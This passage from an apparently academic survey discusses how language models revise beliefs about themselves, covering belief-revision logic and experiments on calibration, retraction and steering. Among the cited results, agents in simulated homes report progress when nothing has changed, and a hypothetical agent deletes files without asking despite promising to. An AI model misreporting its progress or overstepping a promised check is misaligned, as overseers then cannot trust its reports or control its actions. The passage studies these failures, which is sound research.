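In the running example, the model believes that it chooses A 98% of the time, and then outputs B. The two are logically consistent, so by vacuity the model adds "I chose B this time" and keeps all its other beliefs. The same happens after each further B. If the 98% figure is correct, ten Bs in a row have a probability of about one in 100 quadrillion, but they don't contradict it, so AGM never requires the model to change the figure. By contrast, Bayes' rule raised the probability that the self-model was wrong from 5% to 51% after one B.

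The difference arises because AGM treats belief as all or nothing. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) also points out this limitation. Entrenchment describes how easily a believer would give up a belief, not how probable the belief is.

Using a threshold to turn probabilities into beliefs, so that an AI believes anything with a probability of at least 95%, leads to the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a large lottery with one winning ticket, each ticket is almost certain to lose, so the rule requires you to believe of each ticket that it will lose, even though you know one will win. The same problem arises with self-predictions. If an AI faces 200 independent choices between A and B, each with a 98% chance of A, it should believe of each one that it will choose A. But the chance of at least one B is about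 98.2%, so it should also believe that it will choose B at least once. Because a belief set contains all its logical consequences, this one contains a contradiction and therefore every sentence in the language.

Raising the threshold to 99.9% only increases the number of choices needed to produce the contradiction. The model could refuse to combine separate beliefs into one, but that would violate AGM's requirement that beliefs be closed under logic. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry links this paradox to the difficulty of finding a manageable theory that covers both the logic and the probabilities of belief.

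### Ranking functions as a middle course

Wolfgang Spohn proposed an intermediate approach in 1988. A ranking function, $\kappa$, gives every possibility a whole number that measures how surprising it would be. Rank 0 means not surprising at all, and at least one possibility must have it. The rank of a sentence is the lowest rank among the possibilities in which it is true. A believer believes $p$ if $\neg p$ has a rank above 0, and the higher that rank, the firmer the belief. If the believer becomes certain of $p$, possibilities without $p$ drop out and the rest keep their distances from one another:

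$$\kappa(w \mid p) = \kappa(w) - \kappa(p)$$

Here $w$ is any possibility in which $p$ is true. Ranks behave roughly like orders of magnitude of improbability, and the ranks of independent surprises add. If each step up in rank divides the probability by seven, for example, rank 2 corresponds to a probability of about 2%.

Suppose the model in the JSON example assigns rank 1 to having misread the prompt, rank 2 to an unlikely draw, and rank 3 to not following format instructions. It fails to output JSON, rereads the prompt and finds the instruction there, then fails again on a fresh run.

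| Explanation | At the start | After the first failure | After rereading the prompt | After the second failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I misread the prompt | 1 | 0 | ruled out | ruled out |
| Unlikely draws | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| I don't follow format instructions | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

After the first failure, the model believes that it misread the prompt. Rereading rules this out, so it attributes the failure to chance. If chance were the cause, a second failure would require another unlikely draw. That adds 2 to the rank of the chance explanation and nothing to the rank of the explanation that the model doesn't follow format instructions, so the model concludes that it doesn't follow them. Throughout, it keeps its belief about the user's language, provided that a failure there would be a separate surprise with its own rank.

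Ranks therefore allow evidence to accumulate, which the AGM postulates alone do not. They also avoid the contradiction in the lottery paradox. If B has rank 2 in each of 200 choices, then "at least one B" also has rank 2, because a sentence has the rank of its least surprising case. The model can then believe without contradiction that all 200 choices will be A, although the probability of this is about 1.8%. Ranks are suitable for choosing between explanations when reliable probabilities are unavailable. For a forecast such as "98% of the time", the model should still count outcomes.

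### Repeated surprises

The AGM postulates concern a single revision and place almost no limits on how one revision should affect the next. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates for successive revisions. In the second column, the believer learns $p$ first and then $q$.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If $q$ implies $p$, then $(K \ast p) \ast q = K \ast q$ | More specific information makes the earlier, vaguer information redundant. |
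| DP2 | If $q$ implies $\neg p$, then $(K \ast p) \ast q = K \ast q$ | Later information that contradicts the earlier information cancels its effects. |
| DP3 | If $p \in K \ast q$, then $p \in (K \ast p) \ast q$ | If $q$ alone would lead to believing $p$, learning $p$ first doesn't prevent this. |
| DP4 | If $\neg p \notin K \ast q$, then $\neg p \notin (K \ast p) \ast q$ | If $q$ alone would not rule out $p$, it doesn't do so after $p$ either. |

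DP2 can let a model recover beliefs it gave up because of a false report. Suppose a checking program reports that the output was not JSON, and the model gives up its belief that it follows format instructions. A developer then finds that the program was faulty and the output was valid JSON. Because the model had originally predicted JSON, under DP2 it returns to exactly the beliefs it started with, including the one it gave up.

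The idea behind all four is that learning $p$ may move the possibilities in which $p$ is true relative to those in which it is false, but should not change the order of plausibility within either group. So if the model's best explanation for a failure turns out to be false, its second-best explanation remains available, as "unlikely draws" did in the ranking example.

DP1 also implies that revising by "I failed to output JSON" twice has the same result as revising by it once, because every sentence implies itself. To learn from repetition, a model has to record separate events, such as "I failed on run 1" and "I failed on run 2", and its ordering has to rank a broken tendency above a series of unlikely draws as the explanation for several failures.

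An AI that makes only the smallest possible correction to its self-model after each surprise may never arrive at an accurate one, even with unlimited evidence. Aravanis describes work by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets on which revision methods eventually lead to the truth. Lexicographic revision makes every possibility that fits the new information more plausible than every possibility that doesn't. Under suitable assumptions, it can learn anything that any method could learn. Minimal revision, which promotes only the most plausible of the fitting possibilities, can't do this in general.

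### A self that has changed

The discussion so far has assumed that the model was wrong about itself all along. A self-model can also become wrong because a developer retrains the model, changes its instructions or replaces it with a new version. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished these two cases in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). They called it revision when new information concerns a world that has stayed the same, and update when the world has changed, for instance because a robot acted in it. They argued that update requires substantially different postulates from revision.

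Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, illustrates this with two rooms. Someone outside knows the lights are either both on or both off. If a camera shows the light in room B is on, and nobody has entered either room, then the light in room A must be on too. But if a robot has just walked into room B and triggered a motion sensor, the light in room A may be on or off.

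Now suppose a model knows that it follows both format instructions and length limits, or neither, because its developers trained the two together. If a test shows that it follows format instructions, it should conclude that it also follows length limits. If the developers have just retrained it to follow format instructions only, it should not. Update reaches this answer by taking each possibility that the model considered open and changing it as little as the new fact requires:

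$$K \diamond p = \bigcap_{w \in [K]} (w \diamond p)$$

Here $\diamond$ stands for update and $[K]$ is the set of possibilities compatible with $K$. If the model followed both kinds of instruction before, it still does, and if it followed neither, it now follows only format instructions. The model keeps only the beliefs that hold in both possibilities, so it remains unsure whether it follows length limits. This violates vacuity because the new fact was consistent with the model's old beliefs, yet the model gave up its belief that it follows either both kinds of instruction or neither.

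Bonanno argues that revision and update are closer than people usually suppose. Most of their postulates coincide, and AGM revision satisfies a stronger version of a demanding form of update. *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) warns that Katsuno and Mendelzon's form of update relies on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. The formal similarity between the operations doesn't help a model decide which one to use. A model that revises when it should update will conclude that its old records were misleading, although they were accurate for the earlier version. The opposite mistake leads it to treat its old self-model as correct for its time and attribute the failure to a change that never happened. A version number or a dated record of retraining is better evidence of a change than the surprising output.

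### Observations that should not be trusted

The success postulate requires a believer to accept any new information. This is reasonable if the model can see its own output, but less so if a user merely tells it what it did. In Wu's choice-blindness experiment, some models accepted false claims about their earlier choices, as the postulate would require every model to do in every trial. Logicians have several ways to relax the postulate, which they call non-prioritised revision.

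Semi-revision adds the new sentence to the belief base, then restores consistency by removing either that sentence or some of the old beliefs, whichever are worth less. This works only with bases, because a set closed under logical consequence contains every sentence once it contains a contradiction, and the original beliefs can no longer be identified. In credibility-limited revision, the AI first decides whether the new information is credible and leaves its beliefs unchanged if it isn't. In selective revision, it accepts only part of the information. For example, if a user complains, "You deliberately ignored my request for JSON," the AI can accept that the output was not JSON, which it can check, without accepting that it ignored the request deliberately.

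Makinson's screened revision protects a set of core beliefs by rejecting any information that contradicts them. This would be dangerous in a self-model. If "I am honest" were a core belief, the AI would have to reject every report that it had lied, however good the evidence. The AI should instead judge a report by its source, so a complete log of the conversation should outweigh a user's recollection, even when the log is less flattering to the AI.

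### Whether a language model has beliefs to revise

All these rules assume a believer with one set of beliefs. Hase and colleagues question whether a language model has one. Its training text comes from many authors who disagree, so it may simulate believers without being one itself. A change to one simulated author's beliefs then need not affect the others. The model may also be more like a database, in which case its makers are responsible for any contradictions. Training for truthful and consistent answers makes a chatbot more like a single believer, but nobody knows by how much. It is also unclear whether predicting text or imitating a fixed set of approved answers teaches a model how to revise its beliefs when new information arrives.

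Researchers tested one kind of revision by training a small model, with 83 million parameters, on statements about an invented world in which some facts made others likely, such as where people had studied and their probable occupations. They then trained the model further to change a fact and compared its answers with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. In cases where the edit should have changed a related answer, the model gave the edited fact correctly 100% of the time but the related answer only 1% of the time. After one such edit, a woman's most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make the change.

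If self-models behave the same way, training a model to write "I often ignore format instructions" might not change its forecasts for particular prompts. But the test model was tiny, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better. Their experiment also changed the model's weights, so it doesn't show how well a model can revise a belief by reasoning about evidence in a conversation.

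Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that a model trained only to predict text is under no obligation to be consistent, because its task is to reproduce text that is itself inconsistent. Once developers train it to be truthful, its internal states can count as beliefs, and those beliefs ought to be consistent with one another. The paper also proposes a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. Ask it "Is it the case that $p$?", add up the probabilities of all the ways it might agree, $as(p)$, and all the ways it might disagree, $ds(p)$, and calculate

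$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If a model is asked whether it follows format instructions, and it would agree with probability 72%, disagree with probability 8%, and otherwise avoid the question, its degree of belief is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. This measure fails if the model lies, and it can differ from a percentage the model states. Hase and colleagues note that nobody knows whether an edit should target the measured degree of belief or the stated percentage.

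Hofweber and colleagues don't think that rules for changing beliefs over time apply yet to language models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a language model. When a developer edits a model, the change comes from outside and is not the model's response to a reason. That argument is weaker for an agent that reruns its own prompt, reads the results and rewrites its forecast, since the results serve as evidence much as observations do for a person.

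An agent that keeps its self-model as a written list can follow many of the AGM rules whether or not it has beliefs in the philosophical sense. The list is a belief base, and a program can store the evidence for each entry, find which entries led to a failed forecast and leave the others alone. However, AGM cannot express beliefs about one's own beliefs, although later systems such as dynamic doxastic logic can. Camargo points out that AGM also ignores anything that becomes true because of the revision itself. If the list contains "I have never had to correct this list", the first correction makes that entry false, and no AGM postulate requires the agent to remove it.

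## How language models revise their beliefs in experiments

Bayes' rule and the AGM postulates describe how a model should revise its beliefs. Most experiments on how models actually revise them test beliefs about the outside world, such as a patient's diagnosis or an opponent's cards. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) report the experiment closest to a failed self-prediction in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They asked each model to predict whether it would succeed at a task, told it how it had done, and then asked for a prediction on the next task.

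### Forecasts after success and failure

Barkan and colleagues cast each model as a software contractor and offered it nine contracts in a row, each to write a Python function. The model earned a dollar for a correct function and lost a dollar for an incorrect one. For each offer, it stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told the result. All of this stayed in the conversation for later offers.

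To control the success rate, the researchers collected 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, though the two newest models needed slightly different tasks. Each model faced all 512 (2⁹) possible patterns of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts, so half the contracts were solvable. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that predicted its results perfectly would accept half and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

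All the models started out overconfident. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon accepted far fewer contracts, reached the ideal acceptance rate of 50% by the fifth, and made a growing profit. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The later Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make much more money. More capable models tended to learn better, though Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model lowered its average forecast to 50%.

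A forecast above 50% can be reasonable even after a model has failed half of a small number of tasks. Suppose a model starts at 80%, accepts eight contracts and fails four. If its first forecast has the weight of 10 pseudo-observations, the formula for updating a rate gives 67% for the ninth contract. A weight of 2 gives 56%, and a weight of 200 gives 79%. A model that hardly changes its forecast is therefore treating the first one as if it were based on hundreds of earlier results, which is hard to justify for a number it produced on the spot.

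The instructions also contributed to the models' revisions. They told the model to note contracts it had accepted and failed, "because this indicates that you were overconfident", so the experiment shows how well models revise when they are told which direction to revise in. The advice mentioned only failures as a reason to change the forecast, which could have made an accurate model too pessimistic. A model that declines a contract also never finds out whether it could have done the work, so an overly cautious model would get no evidence that it was too cautious.

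Acceptance rates fell much more than stated confidence, which Barkan and colleagues explain by risk aversion. When success earns as much as failure loses, a model that maximized average profit would accept any contract it gave more than a 50% chance of success, but every model's threshold was higher. If a model's threshold is 80% and most of its forecasts are around 85%, a ten-point drop in confidence makes it decline most contracts. Such thresholds, fitted separately for each level of profit, correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. For most models, risk aversion stayed roughly constant as losses mounted, then fell once they had lost more than two dollars. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that failures made the models more cautious without changing their beliefs.

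The models mostly learned that they fail often, but not which tasks they fail. The researchers tested the latter by measuring how reliably a model forecast a higher chance of success on tasks it could solve than on tasks it couldn't. This ability improved only slightly for most models and got worse for several smaller ones. The models that learned successfully corrected one general belief in their self-model, "I am good at this kind of work", but left their beliefs about particular tasks mostly unchanged.

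### Forecasts during a long task

In the contracts experiment, models received a message after every failure. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software-repair tasks and allowed up to 70 tool calls for each task, such as running a command or a test. After every call, the model forecast whether it would succeed at the task. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with each task.

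The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, which at first made their forecasts more informative. But they also slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail, and by the later steps they were worse at telling the two apart than at the start. Several improved again when asked to reflect on the finished solution. Models that could reason before answering did no better than the others.

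The newest models in that study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from eight models that controlled an agent in simulated homes. The models forecast which parts of a task they would complete, and after each action they reported what they had achieved. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier progress without showing an error message. The models had to notice from the next image and the accompanying description that, for example, a door had not opened.

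The models' forecasts of the final result became more accurate as the tasks went on. This is more encouraging than the Sonnet results, though forecasting gets easier as less remains to be done. But the models increasingly overestimated their current progress. They often reported progress when nothing had changed and failed to notice when they had lost earlier progress. Yang and colleagues found that these errors distorted the forecasts and raised the models' confidence without good reason. A model that mistakes a failed action for a success will see no reason to revise its beliefs, even if it would revise them well when told that it had failed.

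### Whether a changed belief changes behaviour

A revised self-model is useful only if the model acts on it. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested this in *Nudgeability* by writing a statement of belief into models' reasoning. The models could either answer each question alone or pass it to a tool, such as a web search. Near the end of a model's reasoning, the researchers inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", then let it continue. The question and the earlier reasoning were identical in both versions.

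A sentence expressing doubt made every model use the tool more often than a sentence expressing confidence did. Across nine open models and two sets of questions, the median difference was 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, it was between 53 and 70 points. But a median of only 42% of the changed decisions were improvements, meaning that the model started using the tool on a question it couldn't answer alone or stopped using it on one it could. That is two points more than if the same number of decisions had been changed at random.

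Some models were more selective; Qwen3-4B, for example, beat the random baseline by 19 points on one set of questions. Without an inserted sentence, most models used the tool slightly more on questions they couldn't answer, so they had some information about their own limits. The effect of the inserted sentence depended little on that information. Saxena and Upadhyay don't claim that a sentence the model writes itself would have the same effect. If it does, a model that writes "I am unreliable at this" after one failure may change many later decisions, including ones it would have got right.

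In other settings, models' actions don't match their beliefs. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models how likely various future events were, such as an AI company reaching $100 billion in revenue. They then showed each model a market's probability for the event and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that believes an event has a 70% chance should bet on it if the market's probability is 50%. No model bet on the side its beliefs favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side more than half the time. The bets weren't random, since each model made the same choice under two different payoff rules about 85–90% of the time. Learning the market price doesn't easily explain the result either, because the price might reasonably pull a 70% belief down towards 50%,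 but not past it.

This seems to conflict with the contracts experiment, in which decisions closely followed stated probabilities. The format may explain much of the difference. Barkan and colleagues asked for the probability and then the decision in a single reply, so the number was in the context when the model decided. Pal and colleagues asked for beliefs and bets in separate prompts, and a bet also required the model to compare its belief with a price. A model that needs to act on a revised forecast should therefore write the forecast down just before acting.

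### Keeping the beliefs that should stay

The model in the previous section had to give up a belief about format instructions while keeping its belief that it answers in the user's language. *AGM-Bench* (2026) uses 2,400 artificial reasoning problems to test whether models can do the same with beliefs about the world. It checks seven models against several AGM postulates, the Darwiche–Pearl postulates for successive revisions, and a requirement that unrelated beliefs remain stable.

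The models nearly always accepted new information and avoided contradictions. But they regularly broke the inclusion postulate, which forbids unsupported additions, and they failed to keep unrelated beliefs stable. Over a series of revisions, they held on to information that a later message had withdrawn and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Two early-2025 models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster over a series.

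*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) studied contraction, in which a believer gives up a belief without accepting its opposite. In the simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority, but the answer is still B because B has the highest score. In a matching version, B's score is lower, so the withdrawal should change the answer.

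All ten models answered correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. The researchers repeated the test with stories whose facts change over time (bAbI) and two sets of logic problems (FOLIO and ProofWriter). The table gives average accuracy, with accuracy after a short written explanation in brackets.

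| Task | Before the withdrawal | After, if the answer should stay | After, if the answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% (74.5%) | 93.1% (91.8%) |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% (79.8%) | 56.4% (80.1%) |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% (53.5%) | 81.3% (80.9%) |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% (41.2%) | 42.3% (58.4%) |

Reasoning before answering helped most where the answer should stay the same, but it left many errors. In some explanations, the models treated a candidate's loss of priority as a disqualification and compared only the other two. Explicit advice to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 points in the cases where the answer should stay the same. All ten models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may do better.

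The same reasoning can apply to a self-model. Suppose a test report and a log of its own outputs both lead a model to believe that it writes valid JSON. If the report turns out to concern a different model, the log still supports the belief, so the model should only become somewhat less sure. A model that makes the mistake Park and colleagues found would instead conclude that it can't write valid JSON.

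### Revising by the right amount

Pal and colleagues also tested whether models change their probabilities by as much as the evidence warrants. They showed each model part of a patient's medical record and measured the probability it gave that the patient had diabetes, then revealed the rest and measured it again. They also had the model estimate how likely the new details would be with and without diabetes, which let them calculate by Bayes' rule what the second probability should have been.

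The typical gap between the actual and calculated probabilities ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of that gap may come from bad estimates of how likely the details were, not from bad updating. But those estimates don't affect a comparison with the real diagnoses, which every model except GPT-4o predicted less well after seeing the whole record than after seeing part of it.

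In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Llama-3.1-70B estimated its poker opponent's cards as the betting went on. Its revisions were three to six times too large, and their size had almost no relation to the strength of the evidence from the opponent's actions (a correlation of about 0.06). A model that revised its self-model this way would react to one B in ten reruns much as it would to four, although one is weak evidence that the self-model is wrong and four is close to conclusive.

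When a model is pressed to change its answer without being given evidence, it should give up weakly held beliefs before strongly held ones. Pal and colleagues tested this by telling models that their answers were wrong. They scored each model from −1 to +1, where +1 meant that its readiness to hold firm rose with its confidence exactly as it should, and −1 meant the reverse. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when the researchers took its confidence from token probabilities, because it gave up its most confident answers most readily. On the same questions, it scored +0.64 when they measured confidence by sampling repeated answers. Any claim that a model defends its strongest beliefs therefore has to specify how strength was measured.

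Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether conversational pressure could make models abandon five beliefs, including that the Earth is round and that two and two make four. Without offering counterevidence, they appealed to friendship or argued that a model can't verify anything for itself. Among eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, they found conversations in which models reversed these beliefs or suspended judgement, though the newer models held out longer. The study doesn't measure how common such conversations are. Still, a model's beliefs about itself, such as "I follow format instructions", are unlikely to withstand this pressure better than its belief in basic arithmetic.

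### How repeated answers shift a belief

A model's earlier answers in a conversation can change what it says next, even when they contain no new information. Statisticians have a test for this kind of change. A sequence of beliefs is a martingale if, at every point, the expected future belief equals the present one:

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{n+k}\mid A_1,\dots,A_n]=\theta_n$$

Here $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the answers so far, $\theta_n$ is the set of probabilities for the next answer, and $k$ is any number of further answers. The belief may move after each answer, but its expected change is zero. The earlier estimate of a 2% rate for B, with a weight of 50 pseudo-observations, meets this condition. One B raises it to 3.92% and one A lowers it to 1.96%. B has a 2% chance and A a 98% chance, so the weighted average of the two results is exactly 2%. If a model could predict that its estimate would rise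 to 5%, it would already have reason to set it at 5%.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context. Before each answer, they read the probability of every option from the model. On a commonsense question they examined closely, Llama's average probabilities shifted over about the first five answers and then settled. The early probabilities therefore moved in a predictable direction, which the martingale condition forbids. Kim and colleagues suggest that a longer list of answers shows the model how variable its answers are, which steadies the next prediction. They note that a stable average is necessary for a martingale but not sufficient.

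The drift mostly disappeared when the researchers started the list with five answers that they had sampled separately from the plain question. These also protected accuracy. On the commonsense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, 50% when its answer came from a long repeated run, and 78% again when the run began with the five separate answers. A belief can settle in the wrong place, then, although the instructions for repeated answering may have caused part of the loss. (A later section covers training that reduces the drift.)

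An agent's failed action can have a similar effect. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models called a tool incorrectly and received an error message. All six then became more likely to write exactly the same call. When they chose the most likely token at each step, they repeated the failed call word for word in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the context, where the model could copy it. In a code-repair test, the error message made models less likely to repeat the failed program, but the program's text in the context had an opposite effect that was typically about 61 times as strong.

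An unexpected B can therefore make another B more likely in the same conversation, however the model explains the first one. If the model revises its forecast to "I choose B more often than I thought", its next few outputs may seem to confirm the revision, even if B still has only a 2% chance in a new conversation.

### Applying the results to a self-model

The experiments with contracts, software repairs and simulated homes test models' beliefs about themselves, but only about their ability and progress. *Nudgeability* gives models a belief about themselves, so it shows how they act on such a belief but not how they form one. The work on repeated answers is a mixed case because the questions were about the world, but the change was in the model's tendency to give each answer. Nobody asked the model to describe that tendency. All the other experiments, from *AGM-Bench* to poker, test only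 beliefs about the world.

A model that revises its beliefs about the world poorly will probably revise its beliefs about itself poorly too. If it fails when an experiment withdraws one of two reasons for an answer, even though a few lines of text contain everything relevant, it has no obvious way to do better when the belief is about itself. Good performance is weaker evidence about how a model will revise its self-model, because the puzzles state every premise, whereas a model's beliefs about itself are mostly implicit in its weights, and it may not be able to say what they rest on. And if a model's self-description is mostly a theory of AI assistants, as Blandfort and Pawar concluded, the model could follow every AGM postulate and still be revising its beliefs about assistants in general rather than about itself.

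The difference is smaller if an agent keeps its self-model as a written list with the evidence for each entry. Revising "I follow format instructions" is then much like revising "B has priority", so the results on withdrawn support apply almost directly. They suggest that an agent should recheck all the remaining evidence for an entry before deleting it, preferably with a program, because asking models to review that evidence helped only a little.

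Even the contracts experiment differs from the running example, because a model that forecasts "I will solve this" and fails can't make the forecast come true next time just by deciding to. In the running example, the model forecasts A and outputs B, and it may be able to choose A next time instead of revising its self-model.

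## Choosing between changing the belief and correcting the behaviour

When a model forecasts A and outputs B, it can bring the two back into agreement by expecting B more often or by producing A more often. The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe gave the standard illustration of the difference in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man's list has butter on it but he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't fix it by changing the list. If the detective wrote "butter" for the same purchase, the mistake is in the detective's record, and changing the word corrects it.

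Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The detective's list is supposed to match what the man buys, while what the man buys is supposed to match his own list. The two lists may be worded identically, for example with only the word "butter" on each.

"I will output JSON" can be a forecast, an intention or a commitment, and what the model should do after a failure depends on which it was. If a developer needs an estimate to decide whether the software needs a fallback, the sentence is a forecast, and the model should change the estimate. If the model writes it while planning a reply, it is an intention, and the model should redo the reply. If the model tells a user who is building a program around the output, it is a commitment, and the model should redo the reply and also warn the user, because the program may already have failed. A rate such as "98% of the time" is nearly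 always a forecast, because hardly anyone intends to fail 2% of the time.

Anscombe allowed for an exception, where the mistake is in the shopping list because it includes something the man could have known he couldn't get. A model makes the same kind of mistake when it promises to remember a user's birthday in the next conversation but has no memory between conversations. It should withdraw the promise, which it couldn't keep by changing its behaviour.

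Many self-predictions are also commitments. An agent that says "I will ask before I delete anything" tells the user what to expect and commits itself to asking. If it then deletes something without asking, it has to correct both its belief about how it acts and its behaviour.

### Predictions that make themselves true

J. David Velleman argued in *Practical Reflection* (1989) that an intention is a kind of prediction. On this view, when you decide to go for a walk, you come to believe that you will. The belief helps to bring the walk about, because people want to understand what they are doing and so tend to do what they expect of themselves. You don't need evidence for the belief beforehand, because holding it makes it true.

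A model's forecast can also make itself true, though in a cruder way. If the forecast stays in the context, it can change the probabilities of what follows. Let $f(r)$ be the chance of A after the model has written that it will choose A at rate $r$. The forecast is accurate whenever

$$f(r)=r$$

and more than one value of $r$ may satisfy this. Suppose, for illustration, that writing "60%" leads to A 60% of the time and writing "95%" leads to A 95% of the time. Either forecast would then be perfectly calibrated, so evidence about past behaviour can't settle which one to write. The model has to ask whether A is better than B. If A means asking before deleting a folder, it should write 95%. (The Brier score also favours 95%, with an average of 0.048 against 0.24, but only because the behaviour has become more predictable.)

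Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) objects that people can intend things they don't believe they will do. Someone may intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home but not know whether they will, because they often cycle past without thinking. A defender of Velleman could reply that the cyclist does believe something weaker, such as "I will stop unless I forget". But the example shows why it helps to keep the forecast separate from the intention. A cyclist who knows they might forget can tie a ribbon to the handlebars as a reminder, which they would see no need to do if they treated their intention as a confident belief that they would stop.

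A prediction can also make itself true without being an intention. Insomniacs who want to sleep may lie awake because they expect to. Similarly, in the tool-calling experiment described earlier, the text of a failed call made models more likely to write the same call again. So when a model writes "I will probably choose B again" and then does, it may not have decided on B, and its choice doesn't show that the forecast was right about its behaviour elsewhere.

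### An odd word and a wrong fact

Suppose a model is writing to a customer about a late parcel and uses "tardy" where "late" was far more likely. The sentence is still true and clear, so it may need no correction, but the model should change the word if the customer asked for simple English. Either way, the model has learned almost nothing about itself, since a long text normally contains several unlikely words. The event can be counted in a log, but the model should not make the rest of the letter more old-fashioned to match, or conclude that it likes old-fashioned words.

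A factual error takes more work to correct. Suppose the model predicted that it would name Canberra as the capital of Australia and then wrote "Sydney". It should correct the answer and anything it built on it, such as a flight time to the wrong city. It should also record one error on this kind of question and lower its estimate of its own accuracy, by an amount that depends on how many such questions it has on record. It should not change its belief that Canberra is the capital, because its own random draw is not evidence about the world, as in the example of the two boxes.

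Models don't reliably make even the first of these repairs. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) asked three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and collected wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton. They kept only the errors the model could have caught, meaning those it contradicted when asked separate questions, such as where Clinton was born. Then they had the model continue from the wrong answer. The best result came from Llama-3.1-8B, which took back 26% of its errors on one set of questions. On another set, OLMo 2 took back only 1.5%.

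To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to tell right answers from wrong ones. The training questions were ordinary trivia, unrelated to retraction. On the test questions, the classifier's output only weakly predicted whether an answer was correct, but it predicted much better whether the model would retract it. The model's uncertainty predicted retraction much less well than the classifier's output did. Yang and Jia interpret this output as the model's belief at that moment, which can differ from what the model would answer if asked directly.

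They then changed this momentary belief by taking the average difference in internal activity between right and wrong trivia answers and adding or subtracting it at the last token of the model's answer. Pushing towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of the time, and pushing towards "right" brought retractions close to zero. Part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing. When pushed towards "right", it more often ended its reply straight after the name, whereas a push towards "wrong" tended to make it go on and mention details such as the person's birthplace, which gave it a chance to detect the conflict.

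The 70% covers the whole test set, correct answers included, so the push made the models more likely to retract answers but no better at recognising when they should. In arithmetic problems where Llama had made a mistake partway through, applying the push at the mistake led to the right final answer in 20% of cases. The study left out models that reason at length, which often write "wait, no" unprompted, so the low retraction rates probably don't describe current systems. But a model can know a fact and still not doubt an answer that contradicts it, so after writing "Sydney", it may do better to answer afresh what the capital of Australia is than to check whether its answer was right.

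### Getting back on track in the middle of an answer

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied corrections that begin while the cause of the error is still active. They asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and boosted an unrelated concept inside the model at every token. In one case, where the concept was human body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. Another model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75, which lost marks partly for mentioning an irrelevant law of optics.

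Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in about half of those, or 3.8% of all answers. The four smaller models each recovered in less than 1% of their answers. Without the interference, there were no observed restarts in 7,892 trials. The count includes only restarts that the model announced in words, so it misses any case where a model changed course without saying so.

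A model seems able to notice the problem by reading its own text as it would anyone else's, without special access to the interference. When the researchers gave an undisturbed model an off-topic opening to continue, it tried to correct course 7–13.5% of the time and succeeded in about 95% of those attempts. Under interference, it tried 2–3% of the time and succeeded in about half of those attempts. Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain this way, because answers improved 2.1 times as much after a model's own correction as after an on-topic opening of the same length that the researchers supplied.

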